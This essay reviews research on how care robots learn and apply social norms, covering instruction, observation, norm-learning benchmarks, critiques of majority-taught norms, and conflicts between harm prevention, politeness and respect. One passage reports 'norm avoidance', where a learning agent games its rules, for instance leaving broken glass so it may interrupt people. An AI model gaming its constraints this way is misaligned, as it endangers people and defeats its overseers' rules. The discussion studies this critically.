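Instruction is the most direct way for a robot to learn a norm, as when a nurse tells it to knock or the hospital puts up a "Quiet please" sign. The robot can also learn from instructions how common a norm is ("Everybody here is making a donation") and, through words such as "suggested" or "required", how strongly people demand it. But people rarely state their norms. Few laws appear on public signs, and spoken instructions may be even rarer. Instructions are also incomplete. A nurse who tells the robot to knock before entering probably won't add that it should not knock at three in the morning.

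Examples of behavior are easier to find. A newcomer to a cafeteria can see whether people clear away their own dishes, and children as young as two or three infer norms from what others do. But a robot can learn prescriptions much better than prohibitions by watching people, because obeying a prohibition usually involves no visible action. In a month on a ward, a robot might never see a visitor read another patient's chart or juggle, and it could not tell from this which of the two people forbid. Norms are also hard to distinguish from preferences by observation, as at the ice-cream stand, but uniform behavior is a clue that there is a norm. People wait in line in much the same way but eat their ice cream in many different ways.

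The consequences of a behavior are another clue to whether a norm is behind it. Everyone at the stand would rather order at once, so those who wait are giving something up, probably because of a norm. Behavior that benefits others, such as tipping or holding a door, also suggests a norm. To use this evidence, a robot has to work out what a person wanted, what else she could have done and who gained from her choice. A nurse who takes the stairs may be leaving the elevator for patients, or she may want the exercise. According to Malle and colleagues, no algorithm could use such evidence in 2019.

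Disapproval is the clearest sign of a prohibition, and a shout indicates a stronger one than a frown. But people show disapproval only after someone breaks a norm, so a robot sees little of it in a well-behaved community, the kind we would most want it to learn from. Praise for ordinary compliance is rarer still. Malle and colleagues remark that nobody gets praised for standing in line or treating others with respect. If so, respect is among the norms a robot is least likely to learn from praise.

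### Behavior without a norm

Two common machine learning methods use some of this evidence. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches people and infers what rewards they are pursuing. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward, which could be a person's approval.

Malle and colleagues doubted that either inferring rewards or learning by trial and error would be enough for a robot to learn norms. Without further information, a program that infers rewards can't separate actions that benefit one person from actions that benefit the community. It also can't detect that some norms apply only to some people. After observing students raise their hands before speaking, it would classify the teacher as repeatedly breaking the rule. A program that learns by trial and error would have to experiment on people. It could practice in a virtual world first,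 but building that world may be as hard as building the norms into the robot.

Both methods also teach a robot how to behave without giving it a norm it could state. A robot might learn that lowering its voice in a patient's room earns the most reward, but the reward would not show whether people demand this, merely like it, or do it out of habit. If a visitor asked why it was whispering, the robot could only answer that whispering had scored best. It also could not detect a conflict between two norms, since it has no separate norms to compare. Malle hoped that after a robot misbehaved, people could check the record of its decisions and find out exactly what went wrong. That would be much easier if the record contained norms as well as scores.

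Some programs do learn explicit norms. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) taught a two-armed robot called Baxter norms about property. They point out that a person who says "Don't, that's Casey's!" to a robot reaching for a mug tells it that the mug belongs to Casey, that it should not pick the mug up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason.

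Baxter stores such norms as rules. One rule forbids throwing away an object that someone owns. When someone stops Baxter from doing something, it looks for a rule that covers the forbidden case and as few permitted cases as possible. If someone later permits a case that the rule covers, Baxter narrows the rule. People can also state a rule directly, but Baxter checks it against earlier examples before accepting it, because people leave out details. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while she is using it. If Baxter is only 75% sure that someone owns a wallet, a rule about owned objects applies with a strength of 0.75, and Baxter leaves the wallet alone if that is above a threshold the user sets.

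In one demonstration, one person taught Baxter not to discard an object, and Baxter then refused when another person asked it to do so. It could also identify the rule behind its refusal. But programmers had to supply the vocabulary for the rules in advance, and Baxter treated any action as allowed unless a rule forbade it.

Language models remove much of the need for a fixed vocabulary. *NormAct* trained a model to look at a scene and state the relevant norm in ordinary sentences, and the model was right 67.3% of the time. *NormAct* scored this separately from planning, which makes sense because a robot can state a norm correctly and still break it.

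### A starting set and a game

Malle and colleagues concluded in 2019 that observation alone would not produce a robot that understands norms. They thought the safest and most effective design for the foreseeable future was a "hybrid" of starting norms and learning.

In the 2020 chapter, Malle and colleagues describe how to do this for a robot that assists nurses. Researchers would collect norms from training materials, hospital manuals and interviews, and ask community members what people should and should not do in particular places. Their studies suggest that such surveys are weakest on prohibitions. Participants listed on average 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions for each place. In another study, 100 people were slower to recognize prohibitions than prescriptions, and worse at telling which ones belonged to a place. Observation tends to miss prohibitions too, so programmers may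 have to write many of them themselves.

The robot then plays what the chapter calls a Norm-Learning Game, in text or virtual reality. A person tells it, for instance, that it is at the front desk and has to deliver Ms. Jones's medication to her room. The robot proposes a series of steps, and people from the community correct it if it has misjudged the context, missed a norm or given a norm the wrong strength. If it plans to walk in because the door is open, a nurse can tell it to announce itself first.

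Nobody gets hurt when the robot makes a mistake in the game, so people can teach it prohibitions without waiting for a real violation. The game also requires them to say what they expect, which they rarely do otherwise. The chapter reports no full test of the method, and a patient's reaction to a simulated robot may differ from her reaction to a real one in her bedroom.

### Pepper asks for permission

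*What am I allowed to do here?* reports an early attempt to teach a real robot by answering its questions. In 2020, two researchers drove a Pepper robot to ten places at Pennsylvania State University, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. Pepper had six actions: talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and walking. It didn't know which of them people allowed where. At each place it followed the same steps:

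1. It turned its head from side to side and recorded a video.
2. It guessed what kind of room it was in, or judged that the kind was new to it.
3. The experimenter typed in the correct name.
4. Pepper picked up to three of its actions at random and asked whether each was permissible there.
5. It stored a first "yes" as the interval [1, 1] and a first "no" as [0, 0]. If a later answer for the same kind of room disagreed, it widened the interval.

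Pepper was right about four of the five places that were new to it and four of the five familiar ones. A round of three questions took about ten seconds.

In the first library, the experimenter answered that talking quietly was not permissible, and in the second that it was. Pepper changed its interval from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. The wider interval shows that Pepper is less certain, but not why the answers differed. One library might have been a silent reading room and the other a place for group study, but Pepper had only one category for both.

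Such conflicts were common. Pepper could ask at most 30 questions, and the answers cover 24 of the 30 combinations of room and action. Six of those 24 got conflicting answers, which take two questions each, so almost no repeated question can have got the same answer twice. The experimenter based the answers on earlier studies of norms, so the conflicts may reflect real disagreement among people. Some of the conflicting answers produced the interval [0.5, 1], apparently because the "yes" came first. If so, the first teacher had more influence than the second, which is hard to justify.

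The experiment tested only whether Pepper could record norms. The researchers assumed that every answer was correct, and they left acting on the norms to later work.

Robots now need much less of this kind of teaching. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested five models on five norms, and the best of them, GPT-4o, answered correctly 98.75% of the time for written scenes and 92.5% for images. A robot with that much general knowledge hardly has to ask whether it may talk loudly in a library, though it may still have to ask about the rules of a particular library.

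### Recognizing norms on video

Familiar norms become harder to apply when they conflict. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,853 questions about first-person videos of everyday activities. After seeing a video, a model picks the most appropriate next action from five options and then the best justification from another five. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. Staying away would be safe and stepping straight in would be helpful, but the best answer is to get to dry ground first.

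The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the justification right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Giving the same answer to every question would score 25.3%. The researchers closely examined 100 of the tasks and attributed over 70% of the errors to faulty reasoning about norms and under 25% to misperceiving the scene. Models did relatively well on safety and worse on making their intentions clear to others. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap between models and people may be smaller now.

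The score measures agreement with a small group of people. An AI model drafted the answers, two people checked each question, and the researchers settled any disagreements. This method is reasonable for a test, but those two people may not share the norms of the residents of a particular nursing home.

Models may also confuse what people are doing with what the models themselves should do. *EgoGapBench* (2026) describes a pilot study with 543 EgoNormia questions. When the researchers added an option that described an action visible in the video, models chose it far more often and their accuracy fell. Adding a random action had no such effect. A care robot with this weakness might see a visitor hug a patient and conclude that it should hug the patient too.

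### Discovering a hidden norm

A model could have learned the norms in these tests from its training data. *NormGym* rules this out by using arbitrary norms. The model controls a newcomer on a grid that represents a place such as a café or a post office, where five to nine other agents carry out their own tasks. The newcomer has a task too, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. A hidden norm might require everyone to use a certain door, pause between moves or line up in a zigzag. Anyone who breaks it gets a red X that everybody can see.

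After 200 steps, the newcomer has to act on its belief about the norm in new episodes, where the shortest route always violates the norm. It succeeds only if it finishes its task without violating the norm. The table gives success rates in percent for the layout the newcomer learned on.

| Type of norm | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | Best human result |
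|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where one may go | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| How or when to act | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
| How to line up | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| Who gets what | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 84.8 | 67.0 |
| All norms | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 90.7 | 88.0 |

The human results overstate how well people typically do. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, and only the best performance for each norm was counted, so each result is the best of about four. The researchers wanted only to show that people could solve the tasks.

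GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell by more than half when it had to discover the norm for itself. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test for household robots, also found that models can follow unfamiliar norms when someone states them. It reversed the house rules in 11 episodes, and some models adjusted their behavior. Models therefore seem to learn best from explicit instruction, which people seldom provide.

The models in *NormGym* learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and hardly anything from watching others comply. Most human participants reported relying on others' behavior, either by itself or together with their own mistakes. The stronger models' beliefs improved for about the first 50 steps and then stopped improving, even though the models kept breaking the norm. When the researchers trained a small model on some norms and tested it on others of the same type,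 its success rate rose only from 0% to 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behavior.

In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It then saw 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but gave up the belief only after receiving a penalty itself. Malle worried that people would teach robots hostility to outsiders, but a robot that reasoned like this could start avoiding some patients even if no one taught it to.

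These results strengthen the case for building in harm prevention, because a robot that learns mostly from its own violations might hand out the wrong pills before it learns not to.

Learning norms on a ward could be easier than in *NormGym*, because real norms are less arbitrary and models already know many of them. It could also be harder, because the game has fixed norms, scripted agents and immediate public penalties, whereas an offended patient may say nothing, or complain to her daughter a week later.

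The scoring also treats every norm as one that should be obeyed. Some norms assign doors or seats by social group, which the game marks by shirt color, and a newcomer gets full marks for following them. This is harmless in a test of learning, but assigning doors or seats by social group in a hospital could be segregation.

### When teachers disagree

When the people teaching a robot contradict each other, Malle proposes asking the community, which he called "thoughtful crowdsourcing". This works well for the norm against stealing, because nearly everyone gives the same answer, but less well for norms on which people are divided.

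Suppose that 60% of the people in a hospital hold a norm, and the robot asks five of them at random. The chance that at least three give the minority's answer is about 32%. If 80% hold the norm, the chance falls to about 6%. A robot that asks only a few people will often misjudge a divided community. Asking everyone would remove this error, but a bare majority is a weak reason to overrule everyone else.

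Sometimes both teachers are right, so the robot doesn't need a vote. If one patient wants it to knock and another finds the noise annoying, it can knock at one door and not at the other. It needs a single rule only when the same behavior affects everyone, as with the volume of its voice in a corridor at night. In other cases one teacher has the authority to decide, as a nurse does about pills.

Someone also has to decide who belongs to the community before the robot can count votes, and that decision may determine the result. A nursing home has residents, relatives, and staff on several shifts, and the residents could be in the minority. If everybody votes on whether the robot may enter bedrooms without knocking, the people who sleep there might be outvoted. Malle's essay doesn't say who should be asked.

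### Seven troubles with following norms

Even a robot that learned its community's norms perfectly might behave badly. In *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, Coggins and Steinert (2023) criticize researchers for assuming that norms represent good behavior. They want research on norm-compliant robots to continue but identify seven problems: norm biases, paternalism, tyranny of the majority, pluralistic ignorance, paths of least resistance, outdated norms, and changes in norms that robots themselves cause.

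Norm biases arise because people who draw up a list of norms tend to choose their own. In the paper's example, Western Europeans program a receptionist robot to ask visitors to uncover their faces, which offends Muslim women who wear a hijab. (A niqab would fit the example better, since a hijab doesn't cover the face.) Paternalism arises when some people decide what is good for others. A company might design a robot to ignore commands that contain swear words, or a robot in a clinic might order patients to lose weight.

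The robots in these examples follow norms and also make other people comply with them. A robot that only avoided swearing itself would leave everyone else free to swear. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* recommends enforcement, suggesting that robots could identify violations and punish them. It would be safer for a care robot to follow norms itself and leave punishment to people, though it would still have to step in sometimes to prevent harm.

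A path of least resistance is a norm that people keep following out of habit after they have rejected it. A company's staff may sincerely believe in equality and still pay less attention to instructions from women. If they helped design a robot that gives orders, they might choose a male voice because people tend to hear male voices as more authoritative. A robot that learned by watching them would copy the habit without learning that they believe in equality.

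Robots can also change the norms they are supposed to follow. People who talk to voice assistants get used to giving blunt commands, and in a 2019 YouGov survey more than half of users said they were rude to their assistants. Patients would have to remember that a robot that behaves like a nurse can't increase their painkillers, and nurses would have to learn not to leave patients alone with it for too long. A robot that kept learning from these people over the years would be learning partly from habits that robots had created.

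### When the majority is wrong

Suppose 51% of the people choosing a robot's norms want one rule and 49% want another. Coggins and Steinert point out that almost half of them will then think the robot behaves badly. Requiring a much larger majority instead would favor what the philosopher John Stuart Mill called dead dogmas, beliefs that people accept because hardly anyone questions them. White Americans generally supported racial segregation for much of the country's history, and a vote at the time would probably have kept it.

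A milder example is the handshake, which spreads germs and makes people touch strangers even if they don't want to. People still shake hands mainly because most of them think it is proper.

Malle's graded scale of demand could help some minorities. Suppose that 60 of the 100 patients in a hospital find knocking a slight nuisance and rate it at −0.2 on his scale from −1 to +1, while the other 40 care about it a lot and rate it at +0.9. Knocking would lose a vote, but its average rating is 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.24, so a robot that went by the average would knock.

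If only ten patients care about knocking and 90 find it a nuisance, the average is −0.09 and the ten lose after all. Averaging also gives extra weight to anyone with strong feelings, including bigots. If most people in a town feel strongly that outsiders don't belong there, the average will reflect their hostility even more than a vote would.

Coggins and Steinert recommend bringing marginalized people into the design of robots. Developers would then at least hear about the ten patients. But consultation does not settle what the robot should do if the ten are still outvoted.

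### Norms that most people dislike

In pluralistic ignorance, people privately reject a norm but follow it because they wrongly believe others support it. Coggins and Steinert cite Prentice and Miller, who found that many students disliked heavy drinking on campus but thought they were unusual. In the 1970s, O'Gorman found that white Americans overestimated how many other white people wanted strict segregation. Bicchieri describes parents who hit their children because they fear their neighbors would otherwise think them weak or uncaring, although many of the neighbors dislike the practice too.

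A robot could miss this whether it watched people or questioned them, since they hide their opinion in both cases. Coggins and Steinert conclude that the robot would acquire inaccurate information. It would be wrong about what people want, but right about the norm as Malle defines it. His definition doesn't cover what people want, so if students drink heavily and expect it of each other, heavy drinking is a norm no matter how many of them wish it weren't.

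Developers could find out by privately asking each person two more questions: whether she would like the norm to end, and how many others she thinks would agree. Suppose 16 of 20 nurses would like to stop calling patients "dear", but each thinks only three or four others feel the same. Comparing the answers would show that the nurses underestimate how many colleagues agree with them, and the hospital could tell them so. Coggins and Steinert suggest focus groups, but these seem less suitable because participants would have to speak in front of the colleagues whose disapproval they fear.

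If nobody checks, the robot may make matters worse, because each time it calls a patient "dear", the nurses have one more reason to believe that everyone else approves.

### Norms that go out of date

When COVID-19 spread in 2020, many people in Europe stopped shaking hands within weeks. Other norms, such as formal dress at the office, fade more slowly. Coggins and Steinert note that the first people to abandon a norm look just like people who are breaking it. Someone who wore a T-shirt to the office 20 years ago may have been careless or may have been early to abandon the norm.

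A robot that updates its norms therefore has to choose how quickly to react. Suppose it estimates how likely people are to shake hands, starting at 1. After each greeting, it moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward 1 if the person shook hands, or toward 0 if they didn't. It offers its hand as long as the estimate is at least 0.5. If the fraction is 2%, it stops after 35 greetings in a row without a handshake. If the fraction is 20%, it stops after four, so four unfriendly visitors in a row could make it give up a norm that everyone else still follows.

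No fraction avoids both mistakes, because the first few refusals look the same in either case. People's reactions can help. If visitors stop shaking hands and nobody seems to mind, the norm has probably gone. If people do mind, the robot can't be sure, because Malle and colleagues observe that strong demand sometimes lingers after a practice has begun to decline. In an epidemic, the quickest solution is for the hospital to tell its robots to stop shaking hands.

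Training data can be out of date too. Coggins and Steinert discuss a method that teaches programs norms from texts such as children's stories, and point out that stories from 10 or 20 years ago may reflect ideas about parenting that people have since dropped. A robot that follows outdated norms could slow a change that its community wants, because the old norm would look more common than it is.

### Would fixed norms solve these problems?

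Malle's fundamental norms are meant to stay in place whatever the community teaches the robot. A norm against harm would give a robot a reason to stop shaking hands during an epidemic, if it knew how the disease spread. A norm of respect would count against segregation, no matter how many people voted for it, and against pressing a diet on a patient who has refused it. Neither norm would help much with questions about office clothes or calling people "dear", but mistakes about these do less damage.

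But a community that can't delete a fundamental norm can still reinterpret it. Supporters of segregation could have taught a robot that respect means helping each group keep to its own place, and the robot would have enforced segregation in the name of respect. Malle also wanted robots to have an "unwavering prosocial orientation", but that might not prevent this, because people who are ruthless to outsiders are often very helpful to each other.

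Harm prevention is less exposed to this problem, at least for injuries. A community can influence whether leaving out a greeting counts as harm, but a broken hip is harm whatever the community thinks. Respect depends more on local interpretation, so programmers would have to supply some of its content, which could be the rules about consent, deception, privacy and refusal. The robot could then learn from the community how to ask before touching someone, but the requirement to ask would be fixed.

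Programmers could also give the person the robot is dealing with more say than the majority. If a patient feels insulted when the robot uses her first name, the robot should stop, even if everyone else on the ward finds first names friendly. The rule would have to cover only how the robot treats her. Otherwise, a patient who felt insulted at sharing a room with someone of another race could use it to have his roommate moved. The rule also wouldn't protect people so used to humiliation that they no longer object.

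When a robot learns a norm that treats groups differently, it could report the norm to someone outside the group that taught it and wait for an answer before following it. Banning all such norms would be too crude, because hospitals have staff-only doors and separate bathrooms. Reporting would have caught the false belief about keeping away from other groups in *NormGym*, and it would also catch such norms when teachers really hold them.

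All these measures give more power to the people who design robots, and Coggins and Steinert's first two objections apply to designers as much as to anyone. Engineers have cultural biases. They also choose built-in norms for other people, so fixing norms to some extent replaces the tyranny of the majority with paternalism.

The charge of paternalism is weaker when a fixed norm restricts only the robot. Coggins and Steinert rely on Mill's principle that people may live as they wish as long as they don't harm others. Requiring the robot to ask before it touches anyone takes away hardly any choices, except from people who want it to grab others. It is much harder to defend a rule that makes the robot scold people for swearing.

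Fixed norms can also go out of date, and the community can't correct them by teaching the robot. A rule written in 2015 that a respectful robot always offers its hand would have been dangerous in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. It would have been safer to fix the duty to respect a refusal and let people teach the robot how to greet them. Somebody must still be able to revise the fixed rules, preferably through a slower and more public process than the one that lets anybody on the ward correct the robot's manners.

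## What to do when harm prevention, politeness and respect conflict

Even a robot with the right norms can face what Malle and colleagues call a norm conflict, in which every available action violates at least one norm. In the *Chappie* essay, Malle gave the example of someone who drops politeness to save a person from harm. MacLachlan's domestic example is interrupting someone whose dinner is about to catch fire. Hardly anyone would put politeness first in either case, but it is less obvious what happens to the politeness norm while it is overridden.

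MacLachlan thinks the duty to show respect still exists in an emergency, but the duty to avoid serious harm overrides it. At most, she says, a person who interrupts owes an explanation later. She also sees a small reason to choose the more polite of two equally quick responses. For example, someone whose partner has gone into labor might leave a seminar quietly instead of shouting the news and slamming the door. Another view is that an emergency suspends the norm of politeness, so the person who interrupts owes nothing for it. If that were right, politeness would give no reason to leave quietly.

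MacLachlan's view is the better guide for a robot. "Excuse me, your dinner is burning" takes no longer to say than "Your dinner is burning, you fool", and only a robot that still counts rudeness against a warning has a reason to prefer the first. The robot should also keep track of whom it interrupted, because it may have to explain itself. It would need to do so to a patient it stopped at a door that looked safe, but not to one who could see the puddle in front of her when it shouted.

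### Strict priority and weighing

Programmers could give harm prevention strict priority. The robot would then always choose the action with the lowest risk of harm and consider politeness only to break ties. Alternatively, they could have the robot weigh the norms against each other by assigning a penalty to every violation and choosing the action with the lowest expected total penalty.

Suppose a robot notices a patient getting up without his walker while a nurse is on the phone. On a scale of badness, a fall is rated 100 and an interruption 5. If p is the probability that he will fall unless the robot interrupts her, staying silent has an expected badness of 100p. Interrupting has a badness of 5, assuming that it always prevents the fall. A robot that weighs the norms against each other interrupts when p is above 5%, while a robot that gives harm prevention strict priority interrupts whenever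 p is above zero.

| Probability of a fall | Expected cost of silence | Cost of interrupting | Weighing | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 5 | Stay silent | Interrupt |
| 1% | 1 | 5 | Stay silent | Interrupt |
| 6% | 6 | 5 | Interrupt | Interrupt |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | Interrupt | Interrupt |

The risk of harm on a ward is never quite zero, so a robot that always put harm prevention ahead of politeness would interrupt people all day, and politeness would hardly ever affect what it did. Staff may also start to ignore its warnings, because even at a risk of 6%, 94 of every 100 are unnecessary. If they ignore half, a warning prevents only half of the falls and is worth an interruption only when the risk is above 10%.

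Weighing has the opposite fault, because enough small discourtesies can outweigh a serious harm. Suppose a patient will certainly fall unless the robot makes a loud announcement that interrupts 21 conversations. If each interruption has a weight of 5 and the fall has a weight of 100, the interruptions total 105 and the robot stays silent. Programmers could raise the weight of a fall to 10,000, so that it would take more than 2,000 interruptions to outweigh one. But the robot would then interrupt a phone call for any risk of a fall above 0.05%, which is close to giving harm prevention strict priority.

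It may be better for the robot to add up harms but not discourtesies, and to compare the total expected harm with the worst discourtesy to any one person. In the announcement case it would compare 100 with 5 and speak up, however many people were talking. It would still stay silent about a risk of 1%. This rule suits brief interruptions of different people, since nobody suffers more because someone else was interrupted too. It doesn't suit 20 interruptions of the same person, or an announcement that wakes the whole ward at night, since the robot should count lost sleep as a harm.

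Either kind of weighing needs a penalty for breaking each norm. Malle and colleagues would derive the penalties from normative demand, but people's ratings of demand can't serve as penalties directly. In Malle's survey of norm words, "forbidden" averaged 10.58 and "frowned upon" 4.25. If injuring a patient is forbidden and interrupting a nurse is frowned upon, a robot that used these ratings as penalties would interrupt only when the risk of injury was above 40%. The ratings can help rank norms, but programmers need another way to decide how much worse an injury is than an interruption.

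### Planning for the least costly violations

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, built weighing into a planner for robots that can't be sure how their actions will turn out. They wanted to avoid a problem in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, where a single conflict can imply that everything is obligatory. A robot that ought to warn a nurse and ought not to interrupt her could then infer that it ought to throw the dinner plates. Their robot doesn't draw inferences from conflicting norms but looks for the plan that violates them least:

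1. Programmers write each norm in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. One norm is not to talk to a person until she has stopped talking.
2. They give each norm a weight.
3. At every time step, the robot either keeps a norm or suspends it. Suspending it costs the norm's weight, and each further step into the future counts 1% less.
4. The planner uses the probabilities of what might happen to find the course of action with the lowest expected cost.

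Kasenberg and Scheutz tested weighted norms on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. They gave a weight of 1 to keeping the rooms clean, 5 to not talking over the person, 200 to avoiding damage to the robot, and 40,000 to preventing injury to the person. An injury therefore counts 8,000 times as much as an interruption, so the robot comes close to giving harm prevention strict priority.

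In one test, there is broken glass on the floor and the robot can't warn anyone. A person has a 12.5% chance of walking in at each step, so ignoring the glass for a single step carries a penalty of at least 5,001. Vacuuming it up damages the robot, but the penalty for that is 200, so the robot vacuums.

In another test, the person is on the phone and the robot can warn them. It needs one step to reach them, and there is an 80% chance that they will still be talking when it arrives, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Once the person knows about the glass, the robot can leave it on the floor forever for a total discounted penalty of only 100. The sum, 103.96, is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

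That is sensible if nobody else ever comes in. On a hospital ward, the next visitor would step on the glass, so the robot's model would have to include people who have not arrived yet.

The discount limits the total penalty for talking over people forever to 500, so discourtesies could never outweigh a certain and immediate injury. But it also reduces the penalty for later injuries. An injury 895 steps away carries a smaller penalty than one interruption now, and if a step lasts a second, that is only about 15 minutes away. Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves call it debatable whether later violations should count for less.

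When Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner suspends a norm, no duty remains in its place. MacLachlan thinks one may owe an explanation in such cases, and temporal logic could express that duty as a norm such as "whenever you interrupt someone, eventually explain why". However, the time and memory that the planner needs grow exponentially with the number of norms, and Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it soon becomes impractical. Their example, with four norms and two rooms, is much simpler than a hospital. They also left strict priority among norms for future work.

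A more recent approach relies less on weights and more on exceptions. In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) has a program learn its task by trial and error while advisors judge whether it is violating norms. The advisors represent different parties, such as the user or the manufacturer, and argue about whether a norm applies. One argument can create an exception to a norm, and another can cancel the exception. For example, a hospital might forbid its robot to interrupt phone calls except to warn of danger, and cancel that exception if the person already knows about the danger. This is close to what Malle wanted from specific norms, and it leaves a record of reasons that people can check.

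Exceptions create a problem that Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. A learning program may exploit the norms, for instance by making a norm inapplicable instead of following it. A robot that is allowed to interrupt people only when they are in danger could learn to leave glass on the floor so that it can interrupt them. Alcaraz's thesis proposes ways to reduce norm avoidance.

Developers could also leave each conflict to a language model, which needs no list of weights or exceptions. The errors that models made on EgoNormia are a reason for caution. Newer models may do better, but it would still be hard to predict how a robot that relies on one would resolve an untested conflict.

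### A patient who begs for morphine

There is little dispute that harm prevention should take priority over politeness, because the person whom the robot interrupts usually wants to be safe. Conflicts with respect are harder to settle, because sometimes a person has decided to accept a risk, and the robot could protect her only by paternalistically overriding her decision.

Malle opens his Robohub article by asking what a robot nurse should do when a cancer patient begs for more morphine and the supervising doctor isn't available to approve it. He does not answer the question.

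The robot has good reason to give her the drug. She knows better than anyone how much pain she is in, and untreated pain is itself a harm. If she is dying, she may reasonably care more about comfort than about living a little longer. Withholding relief because the robot claims to know what is good for her would also treat her like a child.

One reason for the robot to refuse the patient morphine is that too much can stop her breathing, whereas a doctor can still relieve her pain an hour later. Severe pain may also make it hard for her to think about the risk, and the robot may not know what else she has taken.

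But the robot also has a non-paternalistic reason to refuse, which is that it has no authority to prescribe. A human nurse in the same position would normally have to refuse too, even if she thought the patient was right. A robot can respect a person's choices without supplying every drug she asks for, though it must stop when she says no.

Strict priority for harm prevention is little help here, since the patient may suffer harm either way. Weighing the harms gives an answer, but an unreliable one, because the robot would have to guess the risk of a fatal overdose. Suppose that an hour of pain counts as 10 units of harm, a fatal overdose counts as 1,000, and an extra dose would end the pain but has a 2% chance of killing the patient. The expected harm of the dose is then 20 units. The robot should wait if the doctor will be back in an hour, since the pain would amount to 10 units, and give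 the dose if he will be gone for three hours, since the pain would amount to 30. If the true risk is 4%, the expected harm of the dose is 40 units and the robot should wait in both cases.

The robot can't follow Malle and his colleagues' suggestion to refer the trade-off to a supervisor, because the supervisor is missing. A hospital therefore has to prepare in advance. It could have a second doctor on call, or a doctor could decide beforehand how much extra morphine the patient may have on request. Hospitals already use pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers up to a preset limit, and a robot can let the patient decide within such a limit.

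Once she reaches the limit, the robot should refuse and keep trying to find someone who can help. It should tell her whom it has called and when. If it doesn't know when the doctor will come, it should not reassure her that he is on his way.

### An older person who refuses medicine

Suppose an 80-year-old woman at home refuses her heart medicine. Paternalism is harder to defend here than when a robot only declines to do something for a person, because the robot would have to do something to her against her will.

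A robot still has some reason to insist when a patient refuses her pill. She may have forgotten what it is for or believe she has already taken it, and missing it could put her in the hospital. She agreed to the treatment when her doctor explained it, and she may be glad next week that the robot insisted.

But she may have a good reason to refuse the pill. It may make her dizzy and afraid of falling, or she may prefer a clear head to a few more months of life. It is her body, and she will live with the side effects. A robot also can't easily judge whether she understands her decision, and it could put more pressure on her than a person could because it can keep asking indefinitely.

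Mill thought it acceptable to seize a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Once he knows about the danger, the choice is his. By this reasoning, the robot may make sure that the woman knows what she is refusing. It could say, "This is the pill for your heart. Do you want to leave it out today?" If she understands and says yes, it should stop asking.

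Giving harm prevention strict priority would produce the wrong result, because the robot would have to hide the pill in her food, or hold her down if that failed. Harm prevention can have almost strict priority over politeness, but it can't have strict priority over respect.

A patient should be free to refuse medication whatever the danger, but the danger should affect how quickly the robot reports her refusal. The robot can note a skipped vitamin pill for the nurse's next visit, but it should report a skipped insulin injection at once. It should tell the people responsible for her treatment, and her daughter only if the patient has agreed to that.

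If she seems confused, a doctor or nurse has to find out whether she can make this decision. Treating someone against her wishes may sometimes be justified, but the decision should rest with people who can examine her and answer for it. If she could infect others, the reason for insisting on treatment would be to protect them, so insisting would not be paternalism.

While she is well, a patient could also tell the robot to call her sister if she ever refuses her medicine. The robot would then be following her own instructions when it made the call. This works less well if she later objects to the call, because the robot would have to choose between her earlier wish and her present one, and it isn't obvious that the earlier one counts for more. Calling her sister against her present wishes is at least a much smaller intrusion than forcing her to take a pill.

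### How bluntly to refuse an order

Preventing harm sometimes means refusing to do what someone asks. The refusal threatens the person's face, or public self-image, because it implies that she should not have asked. A robot therefore has to decide how politely to refuse.

In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) expected the best refusal to be one whose harshness matched how bad the request was. They showed 58 American adults videos in which a Pepper robot taught two students to play Battleship. When one student left to take a phone call, the other asked the robot either to give a hint on how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot answered with a question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Each participant saw all four combinations of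 request and response and rated them on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a hint | About right | Much too harsh, and people liked the robot less |
| Request to look in the wallet | Probably too mild, but no clear loss of liking | About right |

There was very strong evidence that the rebuke was too harsh for the hint, but only weak evidence that the question was too mild for the wallet. Jackson and colleagues concluded that a robot should err on the side of mildness. This is good advice if the aim is to be liked, but a mild answer can be unclear. "Are you sure?" is not a refusal, and the student could have said yes. If a visitor orders a robot to give a patient a double dose of her medicine, everyone in the room needs to know that the robot will refuse.

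Later experiments tested mildness and vagueness separately. In *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024), 31 people from a university community acted out a scene with a robot that was helping two teammates build a circuit. While one teammate, Sam, was out of the room, the participant asked the robot to reveal Sam's payment code, falsify the team's time, agree that Sam was unqualified, or play a harmless prank on him. The robot refused in one of four styles based on Brown and Levinson's strategies. Participants judged direct, formal language more effective and more appropriate than indirect, informal language.

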